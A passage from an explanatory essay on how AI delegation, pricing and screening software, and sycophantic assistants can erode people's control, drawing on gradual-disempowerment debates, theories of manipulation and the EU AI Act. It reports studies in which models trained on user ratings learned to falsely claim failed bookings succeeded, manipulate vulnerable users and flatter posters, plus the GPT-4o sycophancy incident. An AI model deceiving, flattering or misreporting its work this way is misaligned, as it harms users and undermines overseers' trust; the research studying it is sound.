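Better information for tenants can end the high rents in the two-landlord example. Suppose search assistants help all 20 tenants find the cheaper flats, instead of 16. A landlord who cuts the rent now earns $20,000 in the first month and $30,000 over the next three. The $50,000 total is more than the $48,000 from leaving the rent alone, so the high price is no longer stable. The other landlord's program could make it stable again by keeping its own rent low for five months instead of three. Cutting the rent would then bring in $70,000 over six months, compared with $72,000 for staying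 at $1,200.

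## Why reasonable decisions to delegate can add up to a loss

People's own choices can combine to produce a bad result, just as separate systems can. In the 1950s a passenger railway served Ithaca, New York. It was slow and uncomfortable, but the only reliable way to reach the town in every season. People drove, flew or took the bus when they could and used the train in bad weather. The railway couldn't cover its costs, and in May 1959 it closed the line, to the dismay of commuters.

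The economist Alfred Kahn called this the "tyranny of small decisions" in a 1966 essay quoted in Futility Closet's *A Closed Road* (2016). Each traveller decided only how to make one trip, and no single trip could save the line. The railway added up these decisions and closed the line, but nobody had asked the travellers whether they wanted a town without trains.

To test whether the market had failed, Kahn suggested asking each resident how much she would have pledged a year, in prepaid tickets, to keep the service, and comparing that with what she actually spent on fares. He thought the pledges would have been higher, but his evidence was introspection. The railway therefore illustrates how such a loss can happen but does not prove that one did.

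Something similar could happen in Rosa's building. Suppose the company that owns it has a staffed office and an AI chat line. Tenants use the chat line for small requests because it is quicker, and visit the office only when something goes badly wrong. Visits fall, so the company closes the office. When Rosa's heating fails and the chat line marks her request as resolved before anyone has fixed it, she has nobody to go and see.

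### Ten people who each gain by delegating

Kahn's travellers lost the train all at once, but a loss can also grow with each decision. Suppose ten people, including Rosa, each decide whether to let an AI assistant handle a task. Each person who delegates gains 3 points, and each of the other nine loses 1. When k of the others delegate, Rosa ends up with 3 − k points if she delegates too and −k if she doesn't, so delegating leaves her 3 points better off whatever the others do.

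| People who delegate | Points for each who delegates | Points for each who doesn't |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | – | 0 |
| 1 | 3 | −1 |
| 3 | 1 | −3 |
| 4 | 0 | −4 |
| 5 | −1 | −5 |
| 10 | −6 | – |

If all ten people delegate, each gains 3 points by delegating and loses 9 because the others do, ending up 6 points worse off than if nobody had. Those who delegate are better off than before as long as no more than three people do it, but once five do, even they are worse off. The tenth person still improves her position by delegating, from −9 to −6, so she could honestly recommend it to a friend.

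Reasonable decisions to delegate add up to a loss only if each one harms other people more than it benefits the person who makes it. Some decisions only shift a benefit from some people to others. Suppose Rosa's assistant checks a knee clinic's website every minute and grabs cancelled appointments. If she gains 3 points and the other nine patients lose 3 between them, each of them loses only a third of a point. When all ten use such assistants, each gains 3 points and loses 3, so they are back where they began, apart from what they pay for the assistants.

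The loss of a shared service could outweigh the time people save by delegating. Tenants who use the chat line instead of the office save a few minutes each, but if the office closes as a result, any of them could be left without heating for a week. The same may be true of job applications, since employers learn less from them when everyone has help writing them. It may also be true of expertise within a firm. If every bookkeeper delegates the routine work that used to train beginners, in ten years the firm may have nobody who can spot the software's mistakes.

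The example doesn't apply if delegating takes less than a third of a point from each of the others, or if it helps them, as it would if Rosa's assistant promptly cancelled appointments she no longer needed. It also doesn't apply if the ten can agree on a limit and enforce it, or if someone can profit from selling the old service to those who miss it. The points measure how well off people are, not how much control they have, although losing the office reduces both.

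### Why institutions serve people at all

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) applies similar reasoning to whole societies. It argues that people could lose influence over the economy, culture and the state even if no AI system seeks power and nobody plans the result.

Kulveit and colleagues begin by claiming that institutions have served people reasonably well partly because they have needed people. Consumer spending makes up about 70% of US national output, and payments for labour have stayed at around 60% of it for over a century. Employers need workers, who can leave, and governments need taxpayers, soldiers and officials, who can refuse to cooperate. Even harmful beliefs have had limits, because a belief that ruins everyone who holds it tends to disappear along with them. They think this dependence may protect people more than votes or boycotts do, and that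 it is easy to overlook because nobody has seen institutions work without it.

The economist Tyler Cowen asks in *Gradual Empowerment?* (Marginal Revolution, 2025) when humans were ever in control. Gilens and Page provide some evidence for his doubt. They studied 1,779 US policy issues from 1981 to 2002 and concluded that when most citizens disagreed with economic elites or organised interests, the citizens generally lost. If that is right, the decline Kulveit and colleagues fear may have started long before AI, and the institutions they hope will correct it may already be too weak.

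Their argument can still hold, because it requires only that institutions would treat people worse if they needed people less. They point to rentier states, which live on income such as oil revenue and so depend less on taxing their citizens. *Position* (2026), which proposes a tax on AI tokens (the units of text that models process), makes the same comparison, but says most people in Venezuela, Saudi Arabia and Oman live in abject poverty. That is a poor description of Saudi Arabia and Oman, where oil has paid for extensive public services, so they better illustrate how people can live fairly well but have little say in how they are governed. Norway also has oil and is a democracy, so needing citizens' taxes can't be the only thing that keeps a government responsive.

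### Whether AI removes the need for people

Earlier machines took over narrow tasks such as weaving or arithmetic, and workers moved to other tasks. Kulveit and colleagues expect AI eventually to compete with people at nearly all mental work, leaving little other work to move to. Wages would shrink, so people would spend less and pay less tax. A government with automated police and soldiers would no longer need people willing to carry out its orders. Good wages now wouldn't disprove this, because in a simple model they base on work by the economists Korinek and Suh, wages rise at first, then collapse before automation is complete.

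In the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor expect a much slower change. They distinguish AI methods from applications and from adoption, and think the large economic effects will take decades. They expect people and organisations to keep most of the control, and a growing share of people's work to be controlling AI. Rapid progress in AI capabilities doesn't refute this, because their claim is mostly about how fast organisations change. They don't claim the change will be smooth, and *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* explains that powerful technologies, including cars and social media, have had social effects that nobody could predict from the technology alone.

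Slow adoption would give people more time to respond, but the process Kulveit and colleagues describe is also slow. The two sides disagree more about whether jobs controlling AI will last once a competitor can do without them.

*Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* accepts that wages may disappear, but argues that people would still own capital, which AI systems could invest for them. It adds that if AI systems earned wages, governments could tax those at over 50% and share out the money. Kulveit replied in the comments that people would then depend more on the state to protect their property and collect the taxes. Another commenter added that someone who can still work won't starve if she loses her savings, but a pensioner who loses her pension might.

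Ownership might not be enough even with a reliable state. David Duvenaud, one of Kulveit's co-authors, told Robert Wiblin in an interview that the English aristocracy owned the land before the Industrial Revolution, yet mostly missed out on the new wealth it created. He made a similar point about kings who became figureheads. A commenter on *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* objected that kings didn't lose power gradually and peacefully, since Charles I and Louis XVI were executed.

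The outcome of this dispute matters less to Rosa than to an investor. *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* concedes that economic power would become much more concentrated, and denies only that everyone would lose it. Rosa rents her home and has few savings, so she could be among those who lose it even if the post is right.

### Whether competition forces the choice

According to Kulveit and colleagues, a company that insists on close human oversight will be slower and more expensive than its rivals. It also has to pay payroll taxes and follow safety rules for its workers, most of which don't apply to software. When firms expect to automate a task, they stop training people to do it. Skilled people then become scarce, and firms need automation more.

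*Gradual disempowerment*, a profile by the careers advice organisation 80,000 Hours, points out that the first firms to delegate don't feel disempowered. They succeed, which encourages competitors to copy them, and signs of trouble may appear only much later. The first three people in the ten-person example have the same experience.

*Policy Myopia as a Mechanism of Gradual Disempowerment in Post-AGI Governance* (Sahoo, 2026) extends the idea to public bodies, which might treat human judgement as an expensive bottleneck. In the paper's simulations, it takes 15 to 20 years for people's capacity to govern to fall too far to recover, or 25 to 35 years with some common safeguards. These figures depend on the model's assumptions and are weak evidence about any real government.

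The ten people in the example each act alone, without colluding. Cowen's argument that there is no reason to expect AI systems to collude against people is a reasonable reply to fears of a coordinated takeover, but it doesn't rule out this kind of loss. He points out that a lone individual has always had almost no bargaining power against a united society, yet societies hardly ever unite against anyone except extreme criminals. He also expects AI to be fairly decentralised, with many human owners and checks and balances. But spreading AI among more owners could make it harder for them to agree on a limit.

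*Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* makes a stronger objection. Competition may reward a firm for letting AI make its decisions, but it doesn't obviously reward the owner for giving up the profits. If the leaders of a few governments and AI companies saw that they were losing control, they would also be few enough to make a deal. One of the paper's co-authors answered that they might disagree about how to divide the benefits of cooperating. Some might also agree to let their AI take over after a century if they had wealth and power until then.

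The objection seems right that competition alone doesn't explain why owners would lose everything, but it is less reassuring for employees and tenants. A landlord who can switch off the pricing software still has no reason to do so while it raises his income.

### Whether the losses feed one another

If markets stop needing people, governments could intervene. *How to Count AIs* (2026) relies on such intervention. It expects people to keep the power to vote and to regulate AI, and suggests that redistribution could focus on those who lose their jobs.

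Kulveit and colleagues warn that this moves the problem to the state. Citizens who live on government payments instead of paying taxes become more dependent on a government that has less need of them. Companies that profit from automation can also spend the money on lobbying and advertising that weaken regulation and public support for it, as the tobacco industry did for decades. People may also keep formal authority after losing real power. *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* argued that people with formal power over the state would keep that power. Kulveit replied that many things in the United Kingdom still happen in the King's name, although the King doesn't decide them.

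Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, criticises the paper for including only feedback that makes matters worse. People who see AI taking their jobs may organise, protest or refuse to use it, and he thinks a society is unlikely to slide towards catastrophe without meaningful opposition. This doesn't entirely reassure him, because he expects the conflict itself could be severe. *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* raises the related possibility that if the economy, culture and the state influence one another and all start out serving people fairly well, they might keep one another that way.

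A co-author replied that the influence could easily run in the bad direction instead. That is true, but neither side has measured how likely either direction is. Much may depend on timing. A strike by warehouse workers, for example, hurts the company only while it needs them. People therefore have the most power to resist before they have lost much, when they have the least reason to try.

### From society to one person

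Influence over a society differs from control over one's own life. Rosa never controlled the national economy, so she can't lose control of it. If AI systems ran her country and she had a generous, secure income, she might choose her home and her work more freely than she can today. Or she could lose most of her options while company owners and ministers kept all of theirs. We can explain what happens to her without claiming that humanity as a whole might permanently lose control.

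The claims about being needed matter much more. An employer who is short of staff has a reason to agree when Rosa asks for shifts that spare her knee. If software can do her job, the employer loses nothing by refusing. State payments could replace her wages without restoring that bargaining power.

Rosa can redirect her own assistant or stop using it, at least until she relies on it too heavily. She can't directly change the landlord's software, and would have to act through a tenants' group, a regulator or a rival landlord.

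Rosa would achieve little by acting alone. If she refuses to use the chat line, she waits longer for repairs and the office probably closes anyway. In the ten-person example, she loses 3 points by holding out and spares the others a combined loss of 9, but she still loses 9 because of their choices. Once the office has closed, she can't bring it back by changing her mind.

Researchers know more about how many people use AI than about how many decisions those people hand to it. In a presentation, Narayanan cited figures suggesting that 40% of US adults used generative AI, but for only 0.5 to 3.5% of working hours, with an estimated gain in labour productivity of 0.125 to 0.875 percentage points. This supports his view that adoption is slower than headlines about usage suggest, but the figures are too old to describe work in late 2026. Hours are also a poor guide to decisions, because software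 can reject Rosa's application in a second.

The 2026 survey by Wheeler and colleagues recorded preferences, and Sharma and colleagues studied Claude conversations from December 2025. Neither study can show what share of household decisions people now leave to AI.

Kulveit and colleagues propose tracking the fraction of major corporate decisions made mostly by AI systems, and how much money those systems spend unsupervised. Rosa would learn more from the share of rejected applications that were read by someone with the power to reverse the decision. At the employers that used pymetrics, typically nobody had read the applications that the software didn't recommend.

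## How this differs from manipulation

Manipulation works through a person's mind, by bypassing or exploiting their judgement, though philosophers disagree about whether it requires intent. The software that rejects Rosa's applications reduces her control without changing her mind about anything. Many laws and safety tests for AI concern manipulation, so it matters how much of Rosa's loss of control counts as manipulation.

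### Three accounts of manipulation

*Technology, autonomy, and manipulation* (Susser, Roessler and Nissenbaum, 2019) defines manipulation as hidden influence. On this account, someone manipulates Rosa by intentionally exploiting a weakness in how she makes decisions, in a way she isn't aware of and couldn't easily discover. Persuasion and coercion are different because they work openly, persuasion by offering reasons and coercion by removing every reasonable option but one. Lying counts as manipulation because it steers a person through a false belief. A cafeteria manager who puts the salad at eye level may also be manipulating customers, although Susser and colleagues accept that the benefit could justify it.

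Klenk argues in *(Online) Manipulation* that manipulation can be obvious. He borrows the example of Janice, who has booked a trip to New York. Her father keeps telling her that her parents will be sick with fear, and she cancels out of guilt. She may see exactly what he is doing, but he has still manipulated her. Klenk also objects that if manipulation has to be hidden, whether a salesman manipulates his customer depends on how alert the customer is, and a victim who could have spotted the trick may seem to be at fault.

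On Klenk's own definition, a manipulator aims for a person to do, think or feel something, and disregards whether the chosen method shows her any reasons she has for doing so. He first called this disregard carelessness, but renamed it indifference in *Rethinking Manipulation* (Klenk, 2024) because many manipulators plan with great care. He also replaced the manipulator's aim with the function of the influence, so that a design can be manipulative even if nobody intended it to be. This account is very broad. A politician who uses sound arguments only because they win votes counts as a manipulator, and Klenk admits that the account may cover too many generative AI systems.

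Carroll, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems*, don't settle on one definition. They describe four criteria that a definition could use:

- **Incentive:** influencing people raises the system's score during training.
- **Intent:** the system can be understood as reasoning or planning about how its influence will serve an objective. This makes no claim about whether it has a mind.
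- **Covertness:** the person doesn't know how the system is trying to change her.
- **Harm:** she ends up worse off than she would have been otherwise.

Each criterion is hard to apply. A system may have an incentive and never act on it, and researchers don't agree on how to measure intent. Covertness can be partial, since Rosa may know that software ranks her feed without knowing how. Calling a change harmful requires judging which changes in a person are bad. Carroll and colleagues lean towards requiring covertness, because a person who knows about the influence and agrees to it has been persuaded rather than manipulated. Other definitions also centre on covertness, including the one in *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster* (2026), which concerns AI systems that covertly steer people towards a hidden objective.

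The table applies the three accounts to four cases. In the first, a salesman tells Rosa that her bookkeeping course won't run on her old laptop, which he knows is false, and she buys a new one.

| Case | Hidden influence | Indifference to reasons | The four criteria |
|---|---|---|---|
| A salesman lies to Rosa | Manipulation | Manipulation | All four met |
| A feed tuned for viewing time | Only if someone means to exploit a weakness | Manipulation | Incentive likely; the rest disputed |
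| An assistant that gains reliance by being right | Not manipulation | Depends on why it gives right answers | Perhaps an incentive, little else |
| Ten employers that share a screening model | Not manipulation | Not manipulation | Harm only |

The accounts differ most on the feed. Sean Parker, Facebook's former president, has said that the company's founders knew they were exploiting a vulnerability in human psychology. If that is true of a feed's designers, they have the intention that Susser and colleagues require for manipulation. But an engineer who sets an algorithm to raise viewing time may have no particular weakness in mind. Klenk's account doesn't depend on what the engineer was thinking. He uses YouTube's "watch next" recommendations as an example, because the algorithm selects a video without regard to whether the viewer has any reason to watch it.

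The assistant earned Rosa's reliance openly, by being right, and nobody exploited a weakness, so this isn't hidden influence. On Klenk's account, whether the assistant is manipulating her depends on why it gives the advice. If it recommends a route because it is the fastest, it has shown her a reason to take it. If it recommends the same route only because accurate directions happen to win approval, it resembles the politician. Two assistants could therefore give Rosa identical directions for a year, and only one would be manipulating her. This is odd, but the difference would matter as soon as a false answer won more approval than a true one.

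The shared screening model doesn't manipulate Rosa on any of the three accounts. It is scored on how well it picks out good employees, and that score wouldn't rise if a rejection changed what she believes or wants. It doesn't coerce her either, because nobody is trying to push her towards a particular choice. The same is true of the assistant that takes the good meeting rooms. Both reduce what she can achieve without affecting her judgement, so even a perfect test for manipulation wouldn't detect them.

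*Autonomy and online manipulation*, a reply to Susser and colleagues, argues that a person can be manipulated while remaining fully autonomous, so researchers need separate evidence of manipulation and of lost autonomy. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (2026) follows a similar principle in its tests on public policy, finance and health, which separately measure how readily a model uses manipulative techniques and how much people's beliefs and behaviour change.

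### How training can turn advice into manipulation

Training can change why an assistant gives the answers it does, without anyone intending the change. *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (Williams, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) gave an early demonstration. The researchers started with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small language model that its developer had already trained to behave safely. Other language models played its users and rated its replies. The researchers then trained the model to produce more conversations like the best-rated ones and fewer like the worst-rated ones, and repeated the process.

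In one setting, the assistant tried to book a ticket but its tool failed. Users couldn't see the error and tended to give poor ratings when the assistant mentioned it. The assistant learned to say that the booking had succeeded, or to discourage users from travelling by asking whether they really wanted to go in such bad weather.

In another experiment, users talked to a chatbot therapist about temptations such as drug use. Only 2% would reward the chatbot for encouraging a harmful choice, and their background descriptions suggested that they were gullible or depended too much on it. The chatbot learned to recognise these users and encourage their harmful choices, while giving everyone else appropriate advice. This brought the highest overall rating, because the other 98% would have marked it down for the same encouragement.

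Suppose a company produced such a model by accident. Susser and colleagues would have trouble calling its behaviour manipulation, because no person intended to exploit anyone. It would be manipulation on Klenk's account, because approval, rather than the users' reasons, explains the replies. It would also meet at least three of Carroll and colleagues' four criteria. The fourth, intent, is harder to judge. When Williams and colleagues had a trained model write out its reasoning, the reasoning nearly always justified the harmful advice as good for the user, and it often supported deceiving her for her supposed benefit. That looks like intent, but they warn that written reasoning may not reflect how a model reached its answer.

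The model could even count as benign, because its learned objective is approval and harm is only a means to that end. A benign system can therefore manipulate people, but much of what reduces Rosa's control involves no manipulation.

The obvious remedies worked only partly. Williams and colleagues added standard safety data, up to three quarters of the training material, which improved the model's scores on safety benchmarks but hardly reduced the harmful behaviour. They also used a second model to remove harmful conversations from the training data. This stopped the booking assistant from lying that bookings had succeeded, but it learned to talk users out of booking instead, which is harder to detect.

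These results came from simulated users, and the researchers accept that some of them were unrealistic. A commercial case followed within months, when OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then the model behind ChatGPT, in April 2025. The company began withdrawing it three days after the rollout finished. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the model had started validating doubts, fuelling anger and urging impulsive actions. The update had added users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings to the training signals, which OpenAI thinks contributed to the problem, along with other changes that had each looked beneficial. Some expert testers felt that something was slightly off, but the company released the update because the users who tried it liked it.

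Better modelling of what users like might not have helped. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026) examines reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the standard way of training models on people's ratings. It traces sycophancy to the preferences people express rather than to mistakes in how developers model those preferences. However, the analysis assumes unlimited data and perfect optimisation.

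GPT-4o seems to have become more agreeable with users in general, whereas the model in the 2024 experiment singled out particular people. *Lowering the Bar for Everyone* (Zhang, Xie and colleagues, 2026) helps explain when each happens. The researchers trained a small model on the reactions of simulated users, some of whom privately wanted to hear that they had done nothing wrong. They then gave it 1,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people describe a conflict and the community decides who was at fault.

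Before training, the model told about 34% of the posters who were at fault that they weren't in the wrong. When training gave it no information about what users wanted, it became more lenient with everyone. Each ten-point increase in the percentage of training users who wanted validation raised the 34% figure by three to four points. The figure rose almost as much for posters who asked the model to tell them directly if they were wrong (11 points) as for those who made no request (13 points). The model could still distinguish who was at fault as well as before, but it took a poster's side more readily.

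When users' goals were stated during training, the model targeted posters who said they wanted validation. It sided with at least 96% of them, whether or not they were at fault, and became stricter with other posters who were at fault.

Suppose Rosa asks an assistant for an honest opinion on whether she was wrong to snap at her brother. If the assistant has become more lenient with everyone, it may reassure her because other users liked reassurance. Nobody has singled her out or exploited a weakness of hers, so this leniency is further from manipulation than the 2024 result, but it affects far more people. Assistants that store information about their users may move back towards targeting, since they have more evidence of what each person wants. Zhang and colleagues tested mainly one small model with simulated users, so we still don't know how often either pattern occurs in commercial assistants.

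### Which version of Rosa should judge

Asking Rosa whether she is glad of an influence can't settle whether it was good, because the influence may have changed her answer, as with the survey about her feed. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) presents a mathematical framework for this problem, in which a person's way of evaluating things can change and the AI can influence that change.

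In one of their examples, a recommender can either leave Bob alone or show him conspiracy theories, which would turn him into a believer. He now rates being shown them at −100, but once he believes them, he rates each further one at +100. If leaving him alone scores zero, two rounds of conspiracy theories also total zero, and three total 100. A system that maximises the sum of his ratings will therefore convert him if it plans three or more rounds ahead.

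We can't tell from the numbers alone that this is wrong. Suppose Rosa's assistant talks her into a bookkeeping class. She hates the first evening (−100) and loves every later one (+100). The arithmetic is the same as in Bob's case, but most people would call this good advice. Carroll and colleagues also point out that the influence can seem welcome in a different story with the same mathematics.

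Using Rosa's original wants as the standard would protect her from a system that tries to change them, but it would also stop her from changing her mind. In another of the paper's examples, Alice asks her assistant to refuse all her future requests for unhealthy food, and later asks it to order fast food. An assistant that always obeyed the first request would never let her reconsider. Serving someone's original wants can even make them miserable. Derek, in an example adapted from the philosopher Derek Parfit, longs to be a poet but would hate the life. An assistant that served his original ambition would make him a poet and keep him in a life he hated.

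Judging the system by Rosa's final wants is riskier, because the system can then change what she wants until she approves of it. Carroll and colleagues also consider using the wants she would have developed without the system. A tutor would then get no credit for awakening an interest she would never otherwise have had. Someone could instead choose one version of Rosa as the true one, but people would then disagree about who should choose.

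Carroll and colleagues also propose a more cautious rule. The system may act only if every version of the person that could result would consider the outcome at least as good as if the system had done nothing. In Bob's case, the rule permits only doing nothing, because he and the believer he might become disagree about every other option. The researchers compared eight objectives in all, and each either allowed influence that people might reasonably object to or was too cautious to be very useful. They remain cautiously optimistic, because people help one another acceptably without having solved this problem.

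In an experiment reported in *Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values* (2026), short conversations with a chatbot changed people's moral judgements, and the change lasted at least 14 days. *Constructive Alignment* (2026) proposes limits on how far and how fast a system may shift someone's preferences, compared with how they would have developed under a baseline, which someone has to choose. Such limits would slow the influence of a harmful feed, but they could also slow that of a good teacher.

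Asking Rosa more than once may be a more practical test. Carroll and colleagues (2023) suggest that platforms could ask people how they want to spend their time next month, and ask them afterwards whether they approve of any change. If in January Rosa wanted help to become a bookkeeper, and in June she is glad of it, she approved both before and after the change. If she approves only in June, her approval proves little by itself, and how the change came about becomes important. An assistant that gave her reasons she could weigh is much easier to defend than one that wore her down.

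### Whether anyone wrongs her

A salesman who lies to Rosa wrongs her. It is harder to say who does when ten employers reject her with the same model.

The philosopher Philip Pettit's idea of freedom as non-domination offers one way to identify a wrong when there is no manipulation. Oberman relied on this idea, which Pettit sets out in *Republicanism* (1997), when he counted unused influence over Rosa as a loss. One party dominates another if it has the power to interfere arbitrarily in her choices, meaning that nothing forces it to take her interests into account. A slave is therefore unfree even if the master is kind.

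On Pettit's view, Rosa has a complaint against her landlord if he can raise her rent as he likes and she can't realistically contest it or leave. She may also have one against the vendor of a screening model that ten employers use, since the vendor can change who gets interviews and owes her no explanation. Neither has to behave badly for her to have a complaint. Critics such as Ian Carter and Matthew Kramer reply that power matters only as far as its holder is likely to use it. But Rosa has to plan her life without knowing what the landlord or the vendor will do, and a right to appeal would help her even if both turned out to be kind.

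However, non-domination does not cover the combined effect of the screening and rent software, which left Rosa unable to find a job and a flat that worked together. Pettit holds that only an agent, such as a person or a company, can dominate someone, and no agent controlled the combination.

Iris Marion Young described almost exactly this situation in *Responsibility for Justice* (2011). Her example is Sandy, a single mother with two children whose building is about to be converted. Sandy looks for a flat nearer her job in a suburban shopping centre, but can't afford one there, so she spends her savings on a car to be able to live further out. She finds a small flat, but the landlord wants three months' rent as a deposit. She no longer has that much money, and she and her children face homelessness. The people she deals with follow the rules, and some are kind to her.

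Young calls this structural injustice. It arises when many people, mostly acting within accepted rules, together put a whole group at risk of domination or deprivation while giving others more opportunities. She thinks everyone who takes part in the process shares a responsibility to work with others to change it, though she doesn't blame the landlord or the estate agent for Sandy's position. Those with more power to change the process have more responsibility. In Rosa's case, employers, landlords and software companies would share this responsibility, and so, to a small extent, would the tenants who use the chat line.

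One reply is that Sandy and Rosa have suffered a misfortune rather than a wrong. The economist Friedrich Hayek argued in *The Mirage of Social Justice* (1976) that only people's conduct can be just or unjust. He thought that if nobody designed or could foresee how a market would treat a particular person, calling the result unjust made no more sense than calling bad weather unjust. This reply also guards against accusing everyone, which may lead nobody to act.

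The reply is less convincing once someone knows about the harm and can prevent it. Judith Shklar argued in *The Faces of Injustice* (1990) that a misfortune can become an injustice when people could prevent or relieve it and choose not to. A company that adopted a rule like the one at pymetrics, which reuses applicants' test results, might have wronged nobody if it didn't realise how the rule affected them. But if it learned of the effect, could cheaply offer a second test, and still refused, a rejected applicant would have a complaint of neglect against the company, and she could make it without showing that anyone had manipulated her.

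### What European law covers

Article 5 of the European Union's AI Act, which has applied since February 2025, bans certain manipulative systems. Its main ban on manipulation applies only to systems that use subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques. These must have "the objective, or the effect" of materially distorting people's behaviour by appreciably impairing their ability to make an informed decision. The distortion must also lead someone to make a decision they would not otherwise have made, in a way that causes or is reasonably likely to cause significant harm. A second ban covers systems that exploit vulnerabilities due to age, disability or a person's social or economic situation, if their objective or effect is to materially distort behaviour in a way that causes or is reasonably likely to cause significant harm.

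The words "or the effect" matter for benign systems because they mean a company can break the law without wanting to distort anyone's behaviour. But the word "purposefully" still seems to require intent. *Strengthening the EU AI Act* (2023), written while the law was a draft, suggested judging purpose by a system's incentives, its covertness and whether it can be understood as planning how its behaviour affects an objective. This test would exclude manipulation that happens by chance but include a systematic pattern that no designer wanted. *Manipulation and the AI Act* (2025) considers several other ways to identify intent, including by the designers' aims and the product's purpose, and also suggests asking whether harm was foreseeable, as courts do in negligence cases.

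The European Commission's guidelines, published in February 2025, take a similarly broad view. They say the ban can apply even if nobody meant a system to manipulate people. One of their examples is a system that learns manipulative techniques because these can game human feedback, as happened in the experiments by Williams and colleagues. The guidelines aren't binding, and the EU's Court of Justice has the final say on what the Act means.

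Rosa's feed could fall under the ban, but that would be hard to prove. She would need to show that the feed used a prohibited technique, that it impaired her decisions, and that significant harm resulted or was likely. One wasted evening wouldn't be enough, but the Act's preamble recognises harm that accumulates over time, and *Manipulation and the AI Act* gives the example of losing years to mindless scrolling. *Affective AI Safety* (Ifländer, Plaza-del-Arco and colleagues, 2026) argues that existing safety frameworks deal poorly with such gradual harm, especially when it changes people's emotions and the system is working as designed.

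Article 5 probably doesn't cover an assistant that people come to rely on because it is right. The guidelines exclude lawful persuasion, and accurate advice given openly doesn't impair an informed decision. If Rosa later can't find her way without the assistant, no prohibited technique has caused that.

The shared screening model is outside the ban for a different reason: it doesn't distort any of Rosa's decisions. The Act classes recruitment software as high-risk and sets separate duties for it, including risk management and human oversight. Those duties could help her if the model is biased or nobody supervises it, but they don't specifically require anyone to count the applicants whom all ten employers reject.

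## Why the person affected may not notice

Rosa can challenge a system, or stop using it, only if she realises she has lost something because of it. She cannot see some losses, such as an interview she would have had if two employers had used different software. But people also miss changes they could have seen, such as changes to letters they have read and approved or to habits they could have tracked.

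### Approving the altered version

Suppose Rosa wants the company that owns her building to reopen its staffed office, but would settle for two afternoons a week. She asks her AI assistant to turn some notes into a letter to the other tenants. The letter is clear and she likes it, so she sends it. Her neighbours think she won't compromise, and a few who would have joined a milder campaign stay away.

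In *How AI writing assistance distorts perceptions of AI users and their opinions*, Röttger, Hackenburg and colleagues (2026) tested whether AI drafts change how readers perceive the writers. They recruited 2,939 writers and 11,091 readers in the UK. In the main experiment, 1,501 writers each considered three political proposals. For each proposal, they rated their agreement from 0 to 100, listed their reasons and wrote a paragraph. A version of Claude, ChatGPT or DeepSeek then drafted a paragraph from the rating, the list or the writer's paragraph. The writers edited this draft until it reflected their opinion, then chose between it and the paragraph they had written themselves.

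Writers edited the AI draft only 23% of the time, and usually only slightly. They strictly preferred it to their own paragraph in 63% of cases, and in about half of those they said it reflected their opinion better. They had already written their own paragraph, so they weren't choosing the AI draft simply to save work.

The readers rated both versions without knowing that AI was involved. On a 100-point scale, AI made writers seem about 4.5 points more extreme, 7.8 more confident and 23.4 more informative. Writers also sounded more alike. AI drafts raised apparent confidence by 18.3 points for people whose own paragraphs sounded hesitant, but by only 2.6 for people who already sounded confident. When the model only rewrote a finished paragraph, readers' impressions still changed, but by about half as much as when it started from a rating alone.

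Most writers liked the idea of AI making them clearer, but most did not want it to make their politics seem more extreme. They had nonetheless approved drafts that did so.

Writers may not have known that AI could distort their writing. Röttger and colleagues tested this by giving 669 new writers the same task and showing some of them a warning, once before they edited and again before they chose. Depending on the group, the warning described changes that writers disliked (such as "AI tends to make your political opinion seem more extreme"), changes they liked, or both. None of the warnings reliably changed how often people edited or which paragraph they preferred. The researchers conclude that ignorance is unlikely to explain the choice. They consider instead that writers may be implicitly accepting some distortion because they value the clarity.

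The experiment makes it unlikely that writers chose AI drafts only because they had never heard of the problem. But Rosa could know that AI tends to exaggerate and still not notice it in her own letter. She can't work out from a general warning which sentence to change. She also knows what she meant, so she may read her own milder view into a stronger sentence. And the shift of 4.5 points is an average over thousands of paragraphs, so a writer couldn't be expected to spot it in just one.

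A later experiment gives more evidence for this trade-off. The researchers had a model produce several drafts and picked the one they predicted would distort the writer's position least. This cut the added extremity from 7.4 points to 3.4, but writers strictly preferred the AI draft in only 48.8% of cases, down from 58.9%. The milder drafts also sounded less confident and less clear. Writers may therefore have accepted the extremity because it came with qualities they wanted, without weighing one against the other.

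A better test would show each writer how readers had rated her two paragraphs and then ask her to choose again. If she kept the AI version, she would be making a trade and would still control how she comes across. Switching would mean she hadn't noticed how the AI version changed the way she came across. Until someone runs that test, both explanations remain possible and approval is hard to interpret, as it was when users gave higher ratings to conversations with more potential to disempower them. The stakes were also low, and Röttger and colleagues accept that people might edit more carefully when a job or a friendship depends on the text.

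### Influence that feels like one's own thinking

Those writers at least saw the AI's paragraph as a separate draft, whereas autocomplete puts its suggestion in the middle of the user's own sentence. Suppose Rosa is writing to her brother about her plans and types "At my age". Autocomplete offers "it makes sense to start winding down". She ignores this and finishes the sentence herself, so the suggestion seems to have had no effect.

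*Co-Writing with Opinionated Language Models Affects Users' Views* (Jakesch, Bhat and colleagues, 2023) reports an early experiment on suggestions like this. The researchers asked 1,506 people in the United States to write a short post about whether social media is good for society. Some wrote alone. Others received suggestions from GPT-3, an early language model that the researchers had secretly instructed to argue for one side. In a survey afterwards, 45% of those with the favourable assistant said that social media was good for society, compared with 35% of those who wrote alone. The critical assistant moved people the other way. Both shifts were small, at about 0.2 standard deviations.

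Most people did not notice the slant in the assistant's suggestions. Only 10% of those who agreed with the slant thought the suggestions were unbalanced, compared with 30% of those who disagreed with it. About 34% of those who agreed said the assistant had inspired or changed their argument, compared with 20% of those who disagreed, although those who disagreed also accepted fewer suggestions.

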